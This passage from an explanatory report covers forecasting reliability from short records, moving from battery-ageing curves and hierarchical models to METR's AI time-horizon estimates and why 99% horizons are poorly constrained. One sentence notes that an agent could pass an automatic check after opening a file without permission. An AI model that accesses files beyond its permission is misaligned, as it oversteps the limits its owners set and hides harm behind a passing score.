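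Finally, the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doubling in human time can thus correspond to uneven progress in difficulty.

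## Can the missing part of the curve be borrowed from other units?

A short record of one unit can't show where its curve flattens, but an older unit of the same kind may already have completed its curve. An evaluator can take the early part from the new unit and the late part from the older one. This is justified if the units are exchangeable, meaning the new one could just as well have been any of the older ones.

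### One complete battery

Johnen and colleagues tried this with their 48 batteries, which came from one batch and aged under the same conditions. They picked 36 or 24 batteries at random for training and fitted one common sigmoid to all the training data. Their forecast for every remaining battery was the time when that curve fell to a given share of the initial capacity. They repeated this for 100 random training sets, once with complete training records and once with all but one of the records cut off early.

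| Forecast | Training batteries | Cut-off for the short records | Error, all records complete (cycles) | Error, one record complete (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 80% capacity | 36 | 90% | 109 | 137 |
| Time to 80% capacity | 24 | 90% | 112 | 153 |
| Time to 50% capacity | 36 | 75% | 111 | 133 |
| Time to 50% capacity | 24 | 75% | 112 | 140 |
| Time to 40% capacity | 36 | 70% | 108 | 141 |
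| Time to 40% capacity | 24 | 70% | 111 | 140 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. The common curve for all 48 batteries reaches 50% capacity after about 1,630 cycles. As a share of that lifetime, the error rose from about 7% to between 8% and 9% when late data were missing for all but one battery. With no complete record, the method failed, and forecasts below the cut-off were as unstable as extrapolations from a single battery.

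Johnen and colleagues say the good result requires the complete battery to have followed "a typical degradation path". An evaluator with only one complete record can't check this, because they have no other late record to compare it with. Comparing the early records may not help much either. Dechent, Greenbank and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Li-ion degradation test sample sizes*, cite experiments in which neither batteries' initial health nor their initial ageing rates correlated significantly with their ageing rates later in life, although some other features of early data do predict lifetime.

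Much of the experiment's success also came from how alike the batteries were. Every left-out battery received the same forecast, so even a perfect common curve would have missed by the spread of lifetimes within the batch. Judging from the published errors, that spread was roughly 110 cycles, which is nearly all of the error with complete records. This explains why training on 36 batteries gave hardly better forecasts than training on 24.

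If an evaluator had ignored the sigmoid and used the lifetime of one randomly chosen complete battery as the forecast, the expected squared error would have been twice the variance of the lifetimes, or about 0.024 in squared thousands of cycles. The fit with one complete battery had a squared error of 0.020 to 0.022 for the 50% forecast, so the many shortened records added little.

The forecasts were also short. The common curve falls to 75% capacity after about 1,200 cycles, so the 50% forecast ended at about 1.35 times the length of the shortened records. The table also measures the error of point forecasts, not the coverage of intervals. Johnen and colleagues drew intervals from the shortened records and one complete record and judged them reasonable, but they didn't count how often such intervals contained the capacities of left-out batteries.

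### What the pooled interval leaves out

The pooled fit treats all readings as independent, although late readings from one battery tend to lie on the same side of the common curve. The battery in the earlier worked example has 18 readings, six of them after the first bend. If a battery like this supplies all the late data, those six readings provide little more information about the average battery than one would. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. A nominal 95% confidence interval for the average battery's late capacity would then contain the true value only about 58% of the time.

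The noise estimate is also too small, because almost all the readings come from early life, when the batteries still resemble one another. The prediction interval for late capacities is therefore based mostly on the scatter among early readings.

One complete unit gives no estimate at all of how much late behaviour varies between units. The usual formula for a standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero when n is one. Two complete units give an estimate, but a very poor one. If lifetimes are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for a new unit is

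average lifetime ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the n complete lifetimes and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval extends 15.6 standard deviations to each side with two complete units, 5.0 with three and 2.4 with ten.

### A curve for each unit

A better model gives every unit its own curve and treats the parameters of those curves as draws from a population:

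y_ij = f(x_ij; θ_i) + noise

θ_i ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here y_ij is reading j on unit i, and θ_i holds that unit's parameters, such as its initial capacity and inflection point. The vector μ describes the average unit, and Σ describes how units differ. Engineers call this a general path model (*What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, 2025). Readings from one unit share the same θ_i, so they no longer count as independent evidence about the population. *Reliability Study of Battery Lives* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2022) used such parameters to give each of 20 batteries tested by NASA its own starting level and rate of change.

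The model estimates each unit's curve partly from its own data and partly from the other units, which is called partial pooling. For a single quantity, such as lifetime, the estimate is

w × (estimate from the unit's own data) + (1 − w) × (population average), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation between units and s is now the standard error of the unit's own estimate. Take τ = 110 cycles. If a battery's own data determine its lifetime to within 50 cycles, w is 0.83 and the forecast mostly follows that battery. If the record is so short that s is 1,000 cycles, w is 0.01. The forecast is then practically the population average, and the new unit's test has barely narrowed the range.

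Some early records are more informative than that. Zhou and Howey (2022), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for battery lifetime early prediction*, predicted battery lifetimes from the first 100 charging cycles, which is 5% to 10% of a lifetime. The forecasts therefore extended to 10 to 20 times the length of the record, not far short of the 26 times that the agent's owner needs. The average error was 8.6%, and the hierarchical model was 12% to 13% more accurate than a non-hierarchical one. The forecasts could extend that far because the training data included the full lifetimes of other batteries.

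Borrowing from other units can improve short-term forecasts and still put a curve's ceiling far too low. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020) fitted S-shaped curves to the cumulative cases of 40 countries, with each country's ceiling, growth rate and timing drawn from a common distribution. Forecasts 2 to 28 days ahead were more accurate than those from fitting each country alone, and the advantage grew with the horizon. But a version of the model using data up to 14 May 2020 put the final number of US cases at about 1.76 million. The country passed that total within three weeks and had recorded about 20 million cases by the end of the year.

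*Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020) compared forecasts from a similar model, fitted to 251 regions at the end of March 2020, with later case counts. After two months, nearly half of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of three, with 19.5% too high and 28.7% too low. The median error stayed below 20% only because overestimates and underestimates roughly balanced. In Bangladesh, the actual count was more than 400 times the forecast. Kriston explains that a hierarchical model pulls each region's estimates towards the average, which improves forecasts for typical regions but worsens them where control measures worked much better or worse than elsewhere. Kriston did not assess the model's intervals.

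The assumed distribution of the population matters too. If a batch contains both good and defective units, a single normal distribution describes neither group well. *Residual lifetime prediction for heterogeneous degradation data by Bayesian semi-parametric method* (2025) points out that most of the literature assumes a single homogeneous population, and proposes a model that does not fix the form of the distribution in advance.

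Dechent and colleagues asked how many batteries it takes to estimate the spread between them. They fitted hierarchical models to 1,000 random subsets of each size from five data sets, including the 48 batteries that Johnen and colleagues used. The estimated spread stabilized at about 9 batteries for a one-parameter model, 11 for two parameters and 13 for three. In smaller subsets, the ordinary standard deviation appeared more certain than it was.

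A stable estimate can still be imprecise. The standard deviation of 13 normally distributed values, for example, has a standard error of about 20%. The three-parameter model also lacks the second bend, where the battery curve levels off, so the five-parameter sigmoid would probably need more batteries.

### Resampling whole units

A bootstrap for this model must recreate the differences between units as well as the noise, so adding new noise to the original units' curves is not enough. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) describes a parametric version. For each simulated data set, the computer draws a new random effect for each unit, generates that unit's readings from it, and refits the whole model. To forecast a new unit, the evaluator can then draw one more unit from each refitted population and simulate its late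 reading.

The alternative is to resample whole units. If only one of 48 batteries has a complete record, about 36% of the resamples would omit it, and those refits would have the same problem as the experiment with no complete record. Giving the batteries random weights instead would keep the complete record in every fit, but every refit would then take its late curve from the same battery. The refits could therefore agree closely without containing any information about how other batteries age.

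The same principle applies to AI data. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) tests a formula for how model quality changes with resources on 117 curves. It hides one point at a time and predicts it from the rest of its curve, for 2,025 predictions in total. Predictions from the same curve share data and noise, so the bootstrap resamples whole curves instead of individual predictions.

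### Where the variance comes from

Suppose an evaluator forecasts the lifetime of a new battery as the average of n complete ones. The standard deviation between batteries is 110 cycles, as estimated above, and each measured lifetime has an invented measurement error of 20 cycles. The variance of the forecast error then has three parts:

variance = τ² + (τ² + ν²)/n + ν² = 110² + (110² + 20²)/n + 20²

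The first term is the difference between the new battery and the average one, the second is the error in the estimated average, and the third is the measurement error for the new battery.

| Complete batteries | Differences between batteries | Error in the average | Measurement error | 95% interval (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,100 | 12,500 | 400 | ± 310 |
| 5 | 12,100 | 2,500 | 400 | ± 240 |
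| 36 | 12,100 | 347 | 400 | ± 222 |

Adding more batteries with complete curves reduces only the error in the average. With 36 such batteries, differences between batteries account for 94% of the variance, and further testing of old batteries cannot remove those differences.

These intervals also assume that the evaluator knows the figure of 110 cycles, which can't be estimated from a single complete battery. If the evaluator allowed only for measurement error, the interval for n = 1 would be ± 55 cycles and would contain the new battery's lifetime about 27% of the time.

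The balance is similar for an agent. Suppose its copies have long-run failure rates that vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Over a year of 36,500 requests, chance typically shifts one copy's observed failure rate by only about 0.07 points. Watching more copies would therefore improve a prediction for the next copy much more than watching a few copies for longer.

### A limit that needs no curve

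An evaluator can avoid all assumptions about curves and distributions by comparing the new unit only with the worst complete one. Let each unit have a single outcome, such as its failure rate on day 365. If the new unit is exchangeable with n complete ones, each of the n + 1 units is equally likely to turn out the worst. The new unit is the worst with probability 1/(n + 1), so

P(the new unit does at least as well as the worst complete one) ≥ n/(n + 1)

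The probability is exactly n/(n + 1) if ties are impossible, and ties can only raise it. By the same argument, in a launch of fifty new copies of an agent, all fifty do at least as well as the worst of n complete ones with probability at least n/(n + 50).

| Complete units | One new unit | All of fifty new units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 9 | 90% | 15% |
| 19 | 95% | 28% |
| 99 | 99% | 66% |
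| 950 | 99.9% | 95% |

One complete unit therefore supports a 50% statement, and a 95% statement needs 19 complete units. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives nearly the same threshold for predicting another reading from one group. Its 95% set is informative only with at least 20 readings, one more than 19, because the method keeps borderline values.

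Taking more readings from each unit doesn't lower the threshold. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends conformal prediction to units with repeated readings. According to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026), this method gives each of the K held-out units a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided among its readings. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely large error, which stands for the new unit. With one held-out unit, half of the weight is at infinity even if that unit has a million readings, and the 95% interval is infinite until K reaches 19. The evaluator needs these 19 units in addition to any used to fit the curve.

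Mallick and colleagues also show how to use a few early readings from the new unit to tighten its interval. Their guarantee assumes that the early readings and the one to be predicted come from the same distribution. An ageing unit breaks that assumption, because its failure rate on day 365 may differ systematically from its rate in the first two weeks.

The 95% is again an average over all the sets of units the evaluator might have observed. With 19 independent units, there is a 38% chance that fewer than 95% of future units will do at least as well as the worst one seen. The evaluator needs 59 units to be 95% confident that at least 95% of future units will do so. The limit may also be useless in practice, since the worst of 19 units could have failed completely.

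### When are AI systems exchangeable?

Copies of one agent come closest to being exchangeable. If they have the same weights, prompt and tools, start at the same time and receive customers at random, nothing distinguishes one copy from another in advance. Their shared faults can make their results dependent, but the n/(n + 1) limit still holds for one more such copy because it requires only exchangeability.

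But if a copy starts a year later and a supplier has changed a tool in the meantime, the new copy encounters the change in its first week, and the old copies' records contain nothing about it. All copies of the old model count as a single unit for predicting an agent built on a different model, because they share one set of weights. Nineteen copies of one model can support a 95% statement about a twentieth, but they guarantee only 50% for a copy of another model, even if the two models are exchangeable.

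Copies of a model may share a random seed or worked examples in the prompt, as well as weights. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a language model tends to get certain questions right or wrong together. Independently drawn answers from one model showed no detectable pattern, but one appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples. Varying the seed and examples between copies would therefore make a test more informative, though it would not reveal faults common to every copy, such as a question the model always gets wrong.

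Models from different developers aren't independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At face value, three models with such correlations give an evaluator about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. These figures probably overstate the shared faults, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even forecasters with no faults in common would err in the same direction when an outcome was unexpected.

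*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids much of this problem by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one data set, two closely related Llama models agreed in 97% of such cases. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes, and for more accurate models. Such features explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in agreement, so an evaluator can only partly predict which models share faults.

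Borrowing from old models can make a forecast for a new one worse than not borrowing at all. Successive models are not exchangeable, because developers design each one to be better than the last. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) studies methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a few questions, using patterns learned from other models. When those methods learned from weaker models and then predicted the scores of the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than averaging each model's results on a random sample of questions.

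### The best case for borrowing

Units that differ in known ways may still be exchangeable once the evaluator adjusts for those differences. Many AI models share an architecture and similar training methods, and developers often publish each model's size and amount of training data. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) assumes that size and data improve a model's skills at the same rate in every model family, but that each family has its own starting level. Whether models can share a slope also matters for METR's time horizons.

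To test the assumption, Maia Polo and colleagues left out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the benchmark scores of the larger models. Their method often had smaller errors than the alternatives. When they tested a family of base models, they also removed its instruction-tuned versions from the training data, so that closely related models wouldn't make the predictions too easy. They warn that the method usually needs at least one model from the new family, and that its most flexible version has no guarantee for models very different from those in the training data.

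Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, add prediction intervals. They treat each family's starting level as a draw from a population, using 285 models from 170 families. They tested the intervals on about ten withheld models, keeping smaller models from the same families in the data, and nearly all the 95% intervals contained the observed scores. This is encouraging, but a model's prediction errors tend to be correlated across benchmarks, so the check amounts to at most about ten independent trials. They also say that their families are a convenient grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. The sampling therefore does not guarantee that the next family will resemble them.

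Measuring how similar a new model is to earlier ones can help an evaluator decide when to borrow. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a tool that predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, and reports that its predictions are unreliable for a model with no close neighbour in the data. An evaluator could set a minimum similarity before looking at the forecast, and widen the interval or decline to borrow if no earlier model meets it. Units with similar early results can still differ later, as the batteries' ageing rates show.

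All this evidence concerns benchmark scores, mostly of larger models. The agent's owner needs to know whether the reliability of different agents changes in similar ways over a year of use, and can test that only with year-long records of earlier agents. For each model family in turn, the owner would backtest the forecast from day 14 to day 365, using the complete records of the other families. Each backtest must exclude all copies and versions of the tested family from the training data and count that family as one trial.

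A stricter version of the test uses only families released before the one being forecast, since the owner will never have data from later ones. Five families would still be too few to tell 95% coverage from 80%. An owner with a record from only one family can't run the test, because hiding that family's late data would leave no complete record to borrow from.

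## What do AI time-horizon measurements say about high reliability?

METR measures AI models with a sigmoid and a bootstrap, as Johnen and colleagues did with batteries. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, lies in the middle of the fitted curve. An owner who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time cares about the curve's upper end, where tasks are short and failures are rare. METR's data constrain that end very weakly. For one model, four reasonable fits imply 99% horizons between 8 seconds and 2 minutes.

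### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's task suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, which ranges from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

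METR's Alexander Barry (2026) sets out the statistical model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. METR fits a separate curve for each AI model:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human time and p(t) is the probability of success. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, and the slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time axis, this is a falling logistic curve with its inflection point at h, its ceiling fixed at 1 and its floor fixed at 0. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

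horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). It is calculated from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the improvement can flatten the fitted curve.

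Large families of similar tasks would dominate the fit if every task counted equally, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task. After each round of draws, it recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. The interval's limits come from the distribution of horizons over many rounds.

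This interval shows how much the estimate might have differed if METR had drawn a different set of tasks of the same kind. The calculation assumes that the human times are exact and the logistic shape is correct. The interval is wider than the spread from rerunning a model on the same tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

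### Intervals near the end of the task range

The intervals become wider as a model approaches the limit of the task suite.

| AI model | Tasks in suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 228 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
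| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show the value of longer tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, and the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed considerably. A month later, Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of the long tasks that METR's first published interval for it ran from about 6 to 98 hours. The table shows the interval after METR corrected a mistake in the fit.

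METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, but the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice that. The lengths of the long tasks are also less certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, and leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, it falls by 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Barry traced nearly all of this change to five public tasks in AI research and development. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at three of them, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded on half the attempts or fewer. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation problem, so its scores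 are probably genuine.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more extreme example. It estimates how well an OpenAI model answers questions without first writing out its reasoning. The available tasks were short, and the model scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on many of them, so the fitted horizon of 150 minutes had little support. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. The new 95% interval ran from 8 minutes to an hour, but it depended on these assumed failures.

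In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The November report by Kinniment and colleagues, which gives horizons of up to 27 hours, therefore used new, longer tasks. METR also added open-ended tasks that need judgement, and AI models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. So a long horizon on tasks that a program can score is not evidence of high reliability on tasks that need an expert's judgement.

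### How the curve affects the estimate

A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 shows how the slope affects the horizons. The software had penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. For a strong model, a steeper curve through much the same data crosses 80% at a longer task length and 50% at a shorter one.

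Occasional failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve. Under maximum likelihood, a failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood three times as much as one with a predicted probability of 10%. The best fit therefore avoids predicting near-certain success on easy tasks, and because the curve has only two parameters, it has to become shallower everywhere to do so.

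Barry demonstrated this by changing every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. The failures on short tasks had been raising the 50% estimate, even though they are evidence of unreliability.

Barry then fitted several other curves. Some had thicker tails, which allow more failures on very short tasks, and others assumed no particular formula. Among the reasonable choices, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. The results generally stayed inside METR's wide intervals, so Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

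To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time for each model, refitted the curve, and predicted the model's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models predicted best. Barry attributes this to separate slopes adding more noise than information. Sharing one slope is the limiting case of partial pooling, though each model still has its own horizon.

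Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts took between a third and three times the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the range was a quarter to four times. If a task labelled as 10 minutes takes an hour, a model's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task. The longest labels are probably too long on average, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

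No one can remove this noise from the data, so Barry added more of it in steps, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% to 7 h 38 min and raised its 80% horizon by 9% to 1 h 16 min. Barry stresses how uncertain the correction is. In some simulations the extra noise had no effect on the 50% horizon, and in others it more than doubled that horizon.

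Other corrections to the human times have the opposite effect. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also made the confidence intervals 14% wider.

### A shared curve with a flat stretch

Drew Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their simpler model is

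ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. Each AI model has its own ability α, while the slope β and the function f are the same for all of them. The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces that never decreases as t increases. Barry had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each model. Sharing f means that data from all 26 AI models help determine its shape.

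The fitted function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This most affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of their new 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, which can happen because the bootstrap kept the shape of the curve fixed.

To test the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both the spline model and a more elaborate version did better than Barry's shared-slope curve on all 12 accuracy measures. But the improvement came mainly from those weaker models. For the strongest models, the three fitted curves are nearly the same, and most comparisons for individual models are inconclusive.

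The flat stretch still affects high-reliability horizons read from the strongest models' curves. With h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 (approximately METR's values for Opus 4.6), the logistic curve predicts 97% success on 2-minute tasks and 87% on 30-minute tasks. If those tasks are about equally difficult for AI, the success rates should be nearly equal. A tiny change in the required success rate could then move the horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Human time is a poor guide to reliability within that range, even if it predicts success well across the whole suite.

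### What repeated attempts add

A model's repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, all the attempts succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent, given the success rates from the shared-slope curve, that share would be about 60%. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model allows for this dependence and gives less weight to extra attempts at the same task.

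METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then 2 h 17 min, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks.

A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks, which limits how much retries can help. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed one-third of the tasks, and retries would have achieved almost nothing on those.

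An owner could use the same pattern to improve reliability by assigning an agent only the kinds of task at which it has succeeded in every attempt. But six successes in six attempts are weak evidence of 99% reliability. An agent with a 90% success rate would produce them 53% of the time, and a test at the 95% confidence level would not rule out a success rate as low as 61%.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

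The formula gives a time horizon for any success rate, however high. The table uses h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 again. The right-hand column adds a reliability ceiling, one of Barry's variations, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. With a ceiling c, the horizon for success rate p becomes h × (c/p − 1)^(1/b).

| Required success rate | Horizon with a ceiling of 1 | Horizon with a ceiling of 0.995 |
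|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 11.8 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 95% | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds | does not exist |

A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time has a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds on METR's curve. With the ceiling, the success rate never exceeds 99.5%, even on the shortest tasks, so there is no 99.9% horizon. The two columns differ by only a few percent at the 50% and 80% success levels, where the suite provides the most information.

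Barry chose a ceiling of 0.995 after seeing research in which people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, but says the exact value was not carefully considered. METR's usual ceiling of 1 is also an assumption. An evaluator who fixes the ceiling at 1 assumes that the model is perfectly reliable on sufficiently easy tasks, so the earlier warning about fixing a ceiling in advance applies at the short end of the task range.

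The slope, b, matters almost as much. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the 50% horizon to the horizon at p is ln(p/(1 − p))/b. This distance is 3.3 times as long for 99% as for 80%, so an error in b shifts the 99% horizon much more. The next table gives the 50% and 80% horizons from four of Barry's fits for Opus 4.6, and its last column extends each curve to 99%.

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
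|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope | 12 hours | 71 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Logistic, adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 8 seconds |

The 50% horizons differ by a factor of 1.6 and the 80% horizons by 1.4, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 16. Barry also tried a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, whose very thick tails could make the spread much larger. A Cauchy curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the first row would have a 99% horizon far below a billionth of a second.

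Cross-validation is unlikely to identify the right curve at 99% reliability. If a model's true success rate on some tasks is 99% and a curve predicts 99.9%, the mistake raises the expected squared error by less than 0.0001, even though the true failure rate is ten times the predicted one. The shared slope's better predictions are a good reason to prefer it for the 50% and 80% horizons, but they provide little support for its 99% horizon of 2 minutes.

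Barry's altered record contained no failures on tasks under 15 minutes. Yet a logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours has a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The results on longer tasks determine most of the curve's shape, so its upper end can fail to match the results on short tasks.

### Why METR does not report 99% horizons

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80% reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. The result would also be much more sensitive to the method of analysis and to broken tasks.

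Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. A model with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The current suite's set of short software problems has 66 tasks. A perfect score on them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.4% at the same confidence level, and repeating the tasks would add little because attempts at the same task have such similar results.

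Task diversity matters because a narrow set could omit the kind of task that causes failures in actual use. The labels must also be almost perfect. If broken tasks limited every model's score to 98%, as in the earlier example, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

METR nevertheless expects true horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is weaker evidence than it appears, since each model's 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve. If all the models' curves have the same slope, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons calculated from them must grow at exactly the same rate, whatever happens on short tasks. If success rates have a ceiling of 99.5% that new models don't raise, no model will have a 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon is.

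Even if the proportions stay fixed, a system needs a very long 50% horizon to be highly reliable on long tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a 99% horizon of one hour requires a 50% horizon of about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. With the shared slope, about 0.84 for the figures in the table, it requires 240 hours. These 50% horizons differ almost ninefold, although both slopes fit METR's data reasonably well.

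### Time horizons and unattended work

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs to complete it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent can safely run unattended for that long, because half of its attempts at 12-hour tasks fail.

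An owner also cannot delegate every task shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. With a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and a slope of b = 0.6, the 98% horizon is about 66 seconds.

The benchmark also defines success more narrowly than an owner would. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. When METR had people judge the work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. An agent could pass the automatic check after opening a file without permission, as in the earlier example. METR's curve gives the probability of a passing score, and a high probability does not imply that the remaining failures are harmless.

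Horizons also vary greatly with the type of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. For work inside AI companies, the ratios Naam published for September 2026 imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours from an extrapolation of METR's trend. The comparison is rough because the extrapolation relied on a separate index of model capabilities and some internal tasks may have been impossible. The difference is still large enough that an owner should test a benchmark horizon before applying it to a different kind of work.

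The customer-service agent's owner already has better evidence. If a typical request takes a person 5 minutes, the curve with h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 predicts a failure rate of about 5%. The owner observed 2% in 1,400 real requests. That figure reflects the actual mix of customers and tools and doesn't assume a curve shape, although it covers only two weeks.

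## Do AI agents fail at a steady rate during long tasks?

Some AI agents fail at a fairly steady rate during a task, while others fail mostly at the start or increasingly often as the task goes on. The pattern determines what a test on short tasks implies about long ones. Suppose an agent typically takes ten steps, such as tool calls, to handle a customer request, and its owner now wants to give it jobs of 100 steps. If the agent fails on 2% of the requests, its success rate on the longer jobs could be 53% if the risk per step rises during a job, 82% if it stays constant, or 92% if it falls.

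### Constant hazard

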